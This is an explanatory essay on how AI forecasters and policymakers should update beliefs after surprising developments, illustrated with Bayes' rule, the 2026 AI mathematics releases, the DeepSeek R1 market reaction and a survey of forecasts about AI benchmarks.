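# How Forecasters and Policymakers Should Update After Surprising AI Developments

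## What counts as a surprise and how a belief should respond to it

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, according to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), but both companies moved up their plans to replace their own encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

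After a surprising AI development, a forecaster or an official has to decide what to believe and what to do. AI forecasters assign probabilities to future events, such as a model reaching some ability by a given year, and governments and companies can plan around those probabilities. A surprise may justify changing the probability, the plan, both or neither.

The cryptography case shows that the size of a change in belief does not by itself determine how urgently to act. Three days before the companies' statement, US security agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption at once. These positions are consistent because a break that comes years from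 now could still expose messages sent today. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already harvesting data to unlock once AI breakthroughs mature, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The right response depends on whether delay would do harm, which can justify quick action against even a modest danger, and on whether any available measure would help. If none would, even a large change of belief can justify no action. Anyone weighing a response still needs some estimate of the danger first.

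### Surprises about capability and surprises about harm

A surprise is an event to which someone had assigned a low probability, so the same event can surprise one forecaster and not another. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) review how psychologists and computer scientists use the two words, and distinguish novelty, which is what a person has never encountered before, from surprise, which is a mismatch between expectation and observation. A record test score from a new AI model is new, but it does not surprise anyone who expected a record by spring.

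A surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. Yudkowsky's *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007) points out that if a coin lands heads 95% of the time, one toss in twenty will look like evidence against its bias toward heads. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred events should expect about five of them to happen, and if none does, her estimates are probably too high.

Some surprises about AI concern capability, or what a model can do. Examples include the cryptographic weaknesses and the 2026 mathematical results. In one of those results, covered in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), AI models disproved the "exponential time hypothesis", a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain hard problems. One confirmed success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if later attempts fail.

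In an incident, somebody uses a model to do harm, or a model malfunctions and causes harm without anyone intending it. Afterward, people mostly want to know how often such things happen. One case is weak evidence of that, and estimating the rate also requires knowing how many people use the model, how good its safeguards are and how many cases go unreported. People can easily confuse incidents with new abilities. An incident may involve an ability that models have had for a year, and a new ability may exist for a long time before anyone does damage with it.

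### Bayes' rule in odds form

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a statement. Odds express the same belief as the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives the probability again, 1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

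Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the hypothesis that criminal groups already have AI agents able to break into well-defended company networks without human help. This is her prior, the probability she holds before the news. A security firm then reports a break-in with no sign of a human operator. Such a report could appear even if the hypothesis is false, because investigators misread the logs or because a skilled intruder covered his tracks. The forecaster judges that the report is three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. That number is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, combines it with the prior to give the posterior, the belief after the news:

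posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here 1/4 × 3 = 3/4. Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or 43%.

Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* applies the same figures to a disease, so a reader can check them by counting. Of 100 patients, 20 are ill and 80 are healthy. A test is positive for 90% of the ill (18 people) and 30% of the healthy (24 people). So 18 of the 42 people who test positive are ill, or 43%. A test that was positive for 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy would give the same answer, because once the result is positive, only the ratio between the two rates matters, and it is still 3 to 1.

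The prior matters as much as the evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who began at 5% should end at 14%, and someone who began at 50% should end at 75%. They still disagree, but neither has made a mistake in responding to the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) notes that people with different priors can agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, at least where frequencies or a well-designed experiment fix the numbers. AI forecasters seldom have either. The ratio of 3 in this example is a judgement, and two careful people could reasonably put it at 2 and at 5.

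### Why an improbable event need not be strong evidence

In December 2020, South Africa's PowerBall lottery drew the numbers 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and 20 people held winning tickets. Some alleged a scam. Graphic Online's *South Africa's lottery probed* reported that the chance of that result was one in 42,375,200, but every other combination was equally likely. Every draw of a fair lottery produces a result this improbable, so improbability alone is not evidence of fraud.

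Whether the draw is evidence of fraud depends on how probable those numbers would be if the lottery were crooked. A cheat who wants money has no special reason to pick 5 to 10, and some reason to avoid it, because many players choose patterns and he would have to share the prize. So the likelihood ratio is about 1 or a little below, and the belief in fraud should stay roughly where it was. The large number of winners isn't evidence of fraud either. World Lottery Association's *Ithuba and RNG vendor Szrek2Solutions confirm the validity* attributes it to the popularity of patterns, and the vendor vouched for the draw's randomness. UTS's *Can 433 people win a lottery jackpot?* gives the same explanation for a Philippine draw of six multiples of nine.

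All this assumes that the draw is equally probable under each hypothesis, which is not always true. Suppose a faulty number generator simply counts upwards from a random start. The South African game allows only 15 runs of six consecutive numbers, so the fault would make this particular run nearly three million times as probable as a fair draw would. That is very strong evidence, but if the fault affects one draw in a billion, the posterior probability of a fault is still only about 0.3%. The psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative theory, but not necessarily enough to overcome a low prior.

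The lottery mistake is easy to make with reports about AI because they are full of detail. For example, a particular teenager might use a particular model to shut down a particular hospital's booking system on a particular Sunday. Anyone asked beforehand would have given that a probability near zero, whatever they thought about AI. Most of the details lower the probability by the same factor whether the hypothesis is true or false, so they don't change the ratio. Barto and colleagues use the extreme case of television static to distinguish improbability from change of belief. Each frame of random dots is extremely improbable, yet a viewer soon stops learning from the screen.

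The instinct that startling evidence counts for more is partly right. If a hypothesis makes two events equally probable, the one that is rarer overall supports it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of heart attacks. Even if every heart attack caused both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, chest pain would be a much better sign of one, because fewer people have it for other reasons. Suppose the forecaster starts at 20%, and the report has a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true. If the report has a probability of 0.2 when the hypothesis is false, she should go to 43%. If that probability is 0.02, the likelihood ratio is 30 and she should go to 88%. Surprise is a good reason to look for a rival hypothesis that would have made the event likely, but if there is none, the event was just unlikely.

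### Why expected future belief must equal present belief

Go back to the moment before the report, and let the forecaster consider the next six months. She thinks a report of this kind has a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Her overall probability of seeing one is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. If it comes, she will move from 20% to 43%. If it does not, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, her odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, and she will be at 11%. Weight each result by its probability, using the unrounded figures, and the average is

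0.28 × 42.9% + 0.72 × 11.1% = 20%

This holds whatever the numbers are. The probability of the hypothesis is the probability that it is true and the report comes, plus the probability that it is true and the report does not come. The weighted average is the sum of the same two probabilities. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives this proof and concludes that merely expecting evidence should not shift a belief. A forecaster who is sure that next year's news will raise her estimate should raise it today.

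Under the rule, a belief can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, as long as the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, average out to zero. In the example, her belief has a 72% chance of dropping by 9 points and a 28% chance of rising by 23. She can consistently say that she will probably be a little less worried in six months if she also allows for the smaller chance of being much more worried.

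It also rules out treating opposite outcomes as proof of the same conclusion. Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took fear in prison as proof of guilt, and took calm as proof too, because they believed witches pretend to be innocent. People who take every AI incident as proof of danger, and every quiet period as proof that companies are hiding incidents, make the same mistake. So do people who take quiet periods as proof of safety and each incident as proof that the safeguards caught it. Writing down beforehand what each outcome would mean makes this mistake much harder to make.

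Uneventful months are also evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much one expected to see. Each case in the table starts from a prior of 20%.

| Probability of the event if the hypothesis is true | If it is false | Belief after the event | Belief after no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% | 11% |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 20% | 20% |

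The first three events are equally strong evidence when they happen, but their absence varies greatly in strength as evidence. Each month without a rare event changes a belief so little that people tend to ignore it, but the changes add up. Suppose an event has a monthly probability of 0.09 if the hypothesis is true and 0.03 if it is false, and that the months are independent. One quiet month lowers a 20% belief in the hypothesis to 19%, and a quiet year lowers it to 10%. Now suppose the event happens exactly once in three years, which is about as often as we would expect if the hypothesis were false. Starting from 20%, a forecaster who updates only when the event happens will end at 43%, while one who also counts the 35 quiet months will end at 7%.

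That calculation assumes that conditions stayed the same for three years, but AI has changed in that time. Months without the event under last year's models are weaker evidence about this year's models. They are also weak evidence if nobody could have noticed the event or nobody would have reported it.

### Overreaction, underreaction and the Brier score

Overreaction means moving a belief further than the evidence warrants, and underreaction means moving it less far. The size of the move alone doesn't show whether a forecaster has made either error. A jump from 20% to 43% is correct for a likelihood ratio of 3, and no movement is correct for a ratio of 1. Forecasters can check an update by working backwards from the new belief to the ratio it implies. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 70% has treated the report as more than nine times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false,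 and one who goes to 25% has used a ratio of 1.3. Each can then ask whether she would defend that ratio. Psychologists have found both errors in experiments, so a forecaster cannot correct for one of them by habit.

Testing whether updates improve forecasts requires a measure of accuracy. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

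In the six-month example, the score penalizes both underreaction and overreaction. If the forecaster stays at 20% whether or not the report comes, her expected score is 0.160. If she follows Bayes' rule, going to 43% with the report or 11% without it, her expected score is 0.140. If she goes to 70% with the report and correctly to 11% without it, her expected score is 0.160 again, so her overreaction cancels everything she gained by updating. The expected penalty for a wrong update is the square of its distance from the warranted belief, so going to 16% after the report would add the same expected penalty as going to 70%.

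Only a long run of scored forecasts can distinguish an overreaction from a correct update, because a single outcome can favor the overreaction. If the hypothesis turns out to be true, the forecaster who jumped to 70% scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.33 scored by the one who moved correctly to 43%. By the correct forecaster's own estimate, this will happen 43% of the time.

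## Finding out what happened before changing a forecast

A likelihood ratio is unreliable if the forecaster misunderstands what happened. News of an AI surprise usually reaches her through a headline or a colleague, so before she picks a ratio she should find the primary report and write down its exact claim. Then she should ask who chose to publish it, how many attempts there were, and what people contributed to the result. She needs the exact claim first because she can't count failures until she knows what would have been a success.

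### The exact claim

In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs.

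The episode was decent evidence that models can search the mathematical literature, and almost no evidence that they can produce new proofs. A forecaster who took "solved" to mean "proved for the first time" would have made a large, unwarranted change to their forecast. Dismissing AI mathematics as all hype would also have been a mistake, because seven months later OpenAI shared a genuine AI-generated disproof of an Erdős conjecture on unit distances, as OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* recounts.

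On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of results from an unreleased model. The primary sources are its announcement (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*) and a public repository of 722 manuscripts, which concern 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents 63% of the problems as fully solved and special cases of another 27% as solved. That makes about 234 claimed full solutions, which is the number to use for a forecast about solving open problems.

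### The number of attempts

OpenAI chose which results to release, and a company has obvious reasons to publish its successes. In August 2026 it had released ten results and put the cost of each at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems. If that is right, and the failures cost as much as the successes, the success rate was 2% and each solution cost about $100,000. The rumour is poor evidence, but the calculation shows how much the cost per solution depends on the number of failed attempts.

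Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a model solves 5% of the open problems it is given or only 0.1%, and hears that it has solved one. If the company tried ten problems, the chance of at least one success is 40% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower rate, so the likelihood ratio is 40. If it tried 4,000, the model would almost certainly have solved at least one at either rate, and the ratio is about 1.02. The announcement is strong evidence for the higher rate in the first case and almost no evidence in the second, but it may not say how many problems the company tried.

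OpenAI said it had tried the model on about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model produced solutions or progress on about 9% of them, and full solutions on about 6%. A model with a 0.1% success rate would have solved about four. Knowing the number of attempts as well as the number of successes makes the release very strong evidence against a rate that low, even though more than nine in ten attempts failed.

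The failures matter little to someone asking only whether AI can solve such problems at all, but they matter a great deal to someone forecasting whether AI will prove a particular theorem, who needs a success rate for comparable problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate of 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A forecaster who had applied the earlier rate to the 4,000 problems would have expected 1,800 successes. The 9% rate isn't right for every problem either, because it depends on which problems OpenAI chose. The solved problems include 90 from a list of 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so not all of them were obscure.

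Outsiders can check the proofs but not the success rate. They have no access to the model, so they must take OpenAI's word for the number of attempts.

### Proof code and withdrawn papers

About 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem stated in the code is correct. This nearly eliminates the risk that the paper's result is false, as long as the code states the same theorem as the paper. A small slip in the code can change the theorem. For example, two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem are false if they allow zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

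In the October release, the more common gap was that the code covered less than the paper. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Lean code therefore justifies near-certainty about a particular theorem only after someone has compared the formal statement with the paper's. This comparison is easy for some results. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the most celebrated one, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis on the distribution of prime numbers, is nine lines long and uses standard definitions.

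OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explained that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. The error rate can't be estimated from these withdrawals (0.4% of the 722 manuscripts), because few people can have read many of the papers within a day. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics.

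The shared sign error also shows that the papers can be wrong for the same reason, so a forecaster should not count them as 722 independent successes. But errors on this scale hardly affect the conclusion about the model. If one in five of the 372 results failed, about 298 would remain, or 7% of the problems attempted.

### What people contributed

A result is stronger evidence about a model if people did less of the work. OpenAI said that most of the October results came from one prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of the company's ChatGPT Pro service. This counts against the idea that experts steered the model through each proof. The Riemann result, however, did not come from the standard procedure, so it does not show what the model can do with three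 hours of computing. OpenAI released prompts for only ten results, which limits how much others can check.

People can contribute by selecting among a model's answers as well as by steering it. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted answers to ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that people picked some of these answers as the best of a few attempts. If a model is right one time in four, an expert who can recognise a right answer will find one among four independent attempts 68% of the time, compared with 25% for a user who can't tell which attempts are right.

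A dispute over a biology discovery was mainly about how much people had contributed to it. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

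The dispute raises doubt about whether AI agents can make such discoveries with little expert direction, but not about whether the enzyme system exists. If anything, a second team with the same finding makes its existence more likely. If searches guided by experts often lead to announcements like this one, the announcement is weak evidence that agents can do this without much guidance, even if every fact about the enzymes is right.

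### Discounting an unreliable report

Often the checks leave some doubt. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 if a hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, so that the event itself would carry a likelihood ratio of 10. The forecaster has only a report. She assumes that the report always appears when the event happens, but also in 10% of the cases in which it doesn't. The probability of a report is then

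if the hypothesis is true: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

if it is false: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

The ratio is 0.55/0.145, or about 3.8. Her probability rises from 20% to 49% after the report, whereas it would rise to 71% if the event were confirmed.

| How often the report appears without the event | Likelihood ratio of the report | Belief after the report, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 71% |
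| 1% of cases | 8.5 | 68% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 49% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 33% |

The possibility of a false report weakens the evidence more when the event is rare. Suppose the event were ten times rarer, with a probability of 0.05 if the hypothesis is true and 0.005 if it is false. The event itself would still have a ratio of 10, but with false reports in 10% of cases, the report's ratio would drop to 1.4, and the forecaster should raise the forecast only to 26%. For an unconfirmed event, the size of the two probabilities therefore matters as well as their ratio, because false reports make up a larger share of all reports when the event is rare.

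### When distrust looks like underreaction

Two economists work out the general case in Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*. Their agent hears how a source claims to produce its reports, but puts only some trust in that account, written τ (a number from 0 to 1). She gives the rest of the weight to another theory of where the reports come from. For each hypothesis, the probability she uses is

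τ × probability of the report on the source's account + (1 − τ) × its probability on her other theory

and she then applies Bayes' rule as usual. If the other theory makes the report equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, she moves less than someone who trusts the source completely, and the shortfall grows as the report becomes more surprising. To an observer who takes the source at its word, she seems to be underreacting. By her own lights she is following Bayes' rule.

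One of Noor and Yang's examples is a sender who always gives the favorable report. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure that a company is honest and announces a breakthrough only when it has one, and sees a 20% chance that it would announce one either way. With the original probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 2.5, which raises her forecast from 20% to 38%. Her trust in the company falls from 80% to 36%, because an honest company was unlikely to have such news and a dishonest one was certain to announce it. If the company instead admits that it has no breakthrough, she can lower her forecast to 12% without discounting the admission, since a dishonest company would never have made it.

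People seem to behave somewhat like this. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed (2026) in which subjects changed their beliefs less, on average, when a signal was rarer under both hypotheses, even though the likelihood ratio was the same.

The model can explain why a distrustful forecaster underreacts, but if the source is in fact reliable, she will still update too slowly, however consistent her reasoning. Noor and Yang show that an agent who doubts a source's accuracy and is confident of her own view can treat contrary reports as a sign that the source is bad and discount them, which protects what she already believes. In their model, someone who adjusts her trust to suit each report can make choices that leave her open to exploitation. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down a false-report rate for each kind of source before the news arrives and using it for welcome and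 unwelcome reports alike.

### After a retraction

In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT has large positive effects on students' performance. The publisher later retracted it over doubts about its reliability, but other papers had already cited it hundreds of times, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Anyone who had updated on the study had to reverse that update, along with any based on later articles that merely repeated the study's claim.

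Taking back an update can leave a forecaster at a different number from the one she started with. Suppose the forecaster who went from 20% to 43% on the break-in report then moves to 60% on independent evidence with a ratio of 2. If the break-in report is retracted, she should divide her odds by the report's ratio of 3, which leaves her at 33%. A retraction may also show that the event never happened, which is itself evidence. In the example of the unreliable report, that evidence would lower her forecast to 12%, below her original 20%.

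Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis tested how well people do this in *Retractions*. Subjects saw coloured balls drawn from a box and estimated which of two colours was correct. Some draws were informative and others were noise, and the experimenters sometimes retracted a draw by revealing that it had been noise. Subjects did not fully return to the belief they would have held without that draw. They also changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after a new draw that should have had the same effect. They took longer over retractions and made more mistakes, which the economists attribute to the more complex reasoning required. The balls had no political or emotional meaning, so attachment to a cause is unlikely to explain the results. A forecaster who records the ratio she used for each report can divide by it on paper after a retraction, instead of trying to forget the report.

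### Updating provisionally or waiting

In the example with false reports in 10% of cases, the forecaster who has moved from 20% to 49% should think it 62% likely that the event happened. A conclusive check will move her to 71% if it did and 12% if it didn't, and the average of those, weighted by their probabilities, is 49%. If someone needs her forecast today, 49% is the right answer, because staying at 20% until the report is confirmed would treat it as no evidence.

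Waiting makes sense if a check is coming soon and nobody will use the forecast before then, or if the forecaster can't yet tell what the claim is. Xena waited for the second reason when Anthropic asked for a look at 13 million lines of Lean code for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code would not compile on an ordinary machine, so Xena declined to make any claim about it until Anthropic provided a bigger one. If a check may take months, a provisional estimate with a note of what would change it is better than waiting.

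Both responses were appropriate after the October release, depending on the forecast. Someone forecasting whether AI would solve open research problems in large numbers could update on the first day, because no plausible number of errors would have reversed the conclusion. If the forecast was about a single theorem and the paper on it had no Lean code, the forecaster had good reason to make only a small update until specialists had read the proof.

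## Working out how far the event should move a forecast

Once the forecaster knows what happened, she has to work out how much of it she had not already expected. She can compare the event with earlier forecasts, estimate how strongly it favors one hypothesis over the alternatives, and then ask how much the outcome she cares about depends on which hypothesis is true.

### Comparing the event with earlier forecasts

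From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand on 31 December 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The respondents were more bullish about AI than most people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, according to the research group Epoch AI, which reviewed the results a year later. About half of the questions concerned benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI models.

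| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
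| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The best FrontierMath score rose twentyfold in a year, but a forecaster who had given the median prediction learned almost nothing from it, because the score was close to her forecast. Someone who had predicted a score of 10% should have raised her estimate of how fast AI was improving at mathematics. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, so the same score gave him reason to lower his estimate.

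People can also make the same forecast for different reasons. One person may think human-level AI is decades away because she expects test scores to rise slowly. Another may expect scores to rise quickly but consider them weak evidence that AI can do real work. A high score should change the first person's forecast but not the second's. Epoch AI describes the second view as a crucial difference between Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, and Eli Lifland, whose own median was around 2031.

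Whether an outcome was a surprise also depends on how sure the forecaster was, which a median doesn't show. Suppose two people both said 62% for Cybench, but one was 80% confident that the score would land between 55% and 70%, and the other between 40% and 85%. The actual score of 82% would have surprised only the first. Some respondents gave ranges like these, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did. On revenue, only 58% did, so the revenue result gave the clearest reason to rethink.

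Part of a miss may come from a wrong starting point. The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but Binksmith and his colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points and the true rise was 37, so the wrong starting score accounts for about half of the 20-point miss. The revenue question had a similar fault, since its starting figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. Revenue in fact grew 4.8-fold, and the $11 billion beyond $19.2 billion is the real surprise about growth.

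The survey was still open in December 2024 when OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, so it includes forecasts made before and after the news. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10 points above it afterward. Epoch AI's reviewer admits that he updated too much himself. These medians come from people who answered at different times, so they don't show how far any one person moved. But even if the later respondents overreacted, they ended up much closer to the eventual result than if they had ignored o3.

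### DeepSeek's R1 and the price of Nvidia

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. DeepSeek reported that training the model R1 was built on cost under $6 million. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies rely on, fell 17% in a day because of doubts about heavy spending on AI infrastructure. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company (*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025).

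Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the fall "baffling". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year. The US models DeepSeek was trying to match were about a year old, and its own base model, V3, was somewhat worse, which he thought accounted for another factor of two. A model eight times cheaper to train than the US ones would therefore have been on trend. He put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, V3 was five or six times cheaper. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

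The conclusion depends little on Amodei's figure for the trend and more on what Sonnet cost to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the trend. Amodei's is the fastest, and the slowest has costs halving every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. Even at that slowest rate, one would expect a model five to six times cheaper. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 would have been eight or nine times cheaper, which is somewhat ahead of the slowest trend.

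Amodei had an interest in this, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But Epoch AI came to a similar view of the technology from DeepSeek's technical reports. It estimated that V3 cost about $5.3 million in computing and the extra training for R1 about $1 million. It found no sign that DeepSeek was understating its costs, and judged the company to be about six months behind the leading American labs. DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients during 2024, and V3 had been public since December, so anyone following its papers had most of the news a month before the crash.

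By contrast, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats R1 as a sudden break that overturned the assumption that leading AI needs huge amounts of American-controlled computing power. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules, and the paper contrasts the $6 million cost with training runs of more than $100 million. That comparison overstates DeepSeek's savings if Sonnet cost a few tens of millions to train. The $6 million also excludes staff and experiments, and DeepSeek reportedly owned about $1 billion worth of chips.

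A better objection is that Amodei considered only one of the forecasts that R1 was relevant to. *Anthropic CEO*, a reply to his essay on the website Hugging Face, accepts that models follow a curve but argues that open Chinese models and closed American models had separate curves, and that the Chinese one had now caught up. Amodei himself agreed that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show the expected savings. So R1 gave forecasters little reason to change their estimates of training costs, but a strong reason to change an estimate that China was two years behind. Forecasts of American companies' profit margins should probably have changed too. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for the same amount of output that OpenAI sold for $60, and Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's markup.

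Nvidia's shares had regained their 17% loss by the end of June 2025, but plenty of other news moved them in between, so the recovery doesn't prove that the sellers were wrong. It is more useful to work out what they must have believed. Suppose investors thought that Nvidia would be worth half as much if cheap models reduced the demand for chips, and gave that drop in demand a 10% chance before the news. For the price to fall by 17%, the chance would have to rise to 42%, which takes a likelihood ratio of between 6 and 7. That is a high ratio for a model that was roughly on trend. Amodei argued that cheaper training had always led companies to train better models rather than buy fewer chips, and if he was right, the ratio should have been close to 1.

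Eighteen months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 caused a smaller market reaction. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), and this time investors reacted at once instead of waiting several days for outside analyses. The smaller reaction is consistent with investors already expecting strong, cheap Chinese models, but the evidence is weak because other important news came out on the same days in both cases.

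### Naming the rivals and estimating the ratio

If the event really was unexpected, the forecaster next needs at least two explanations of it. Suppose she gives 30% to the hypothesis that AI agents will be able to run a month-long software project by themselves by the end of 2027. Call this "fast", and the alternative "slow". A new model then gets a far higher score on a coding benchmark than she expected. She thinks that a score this high by now had a probability of 0.3 if progress is fast and 0.03 if it is slow. Her odds go from 3 to 7 to

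3/7 × 0.3/0.03 = 30/7

which is a probability of 81%.

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the 0.03, and few people can tell a 3% chance from a 1% or a 6% chance. With 0.06 she ends at 68%, and with 0.01 at 93%. It helps to try all three values before announcing a number.

Forecasters can estimate the probabilities by looking at what people who believed each hypothesis had predicted. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did. Very high or very low scores would have made one group much more accurate than the other. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in their accuracy, so the 2025 benchmark results, though impressive, were poor evidence for either side.

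She should also ask whether "slow" covers more than one story. Perhaps progress is slow but the company prepared its model for this particular test. That worry came up over o3, because OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions. Suppose the forecaster splits her 70% for "slow" into 60% for ordinary slow progress and 10% for slow progress with a model tuned to the test, and thinks the high score had a probability of 0.3 in the tuned case as well. The weights are then

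fast: 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.090

slow: 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018

slow, but tuned to the test: 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.030

and "fast" gets 0.090/0.138, or 65%. An explanation that she had thought only 10% likely has taken 16 points off the answer. This is the usual way in which a careful-looking update goes wrong: the arithmetic is fine, but the likelihood ratio compares the favored hypothesis with only the weakest of its rivals.

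### Counting the same evidence twice

New models usually arrive with many benchmark scores. Suppose the model in the example also gets a very high score on a second coding benchmark, and that this score, taken alone, would also have had a probability of 0.3 if progress is fast and 0.03 if it is slow. The forecaster can multiply the odds by 10 again, raising the probability of fast progress from 81% to 98%, only if the two scores are independent given the speed of progress.

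The multiplication is correct only if, within each hypothesis, the first score doesn't help predict the second, but it usually helps a lot. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. A model that does very well on one programming test will probably do well on another, even if progress is generally slow and its developer happened to make it unusually good at programming.

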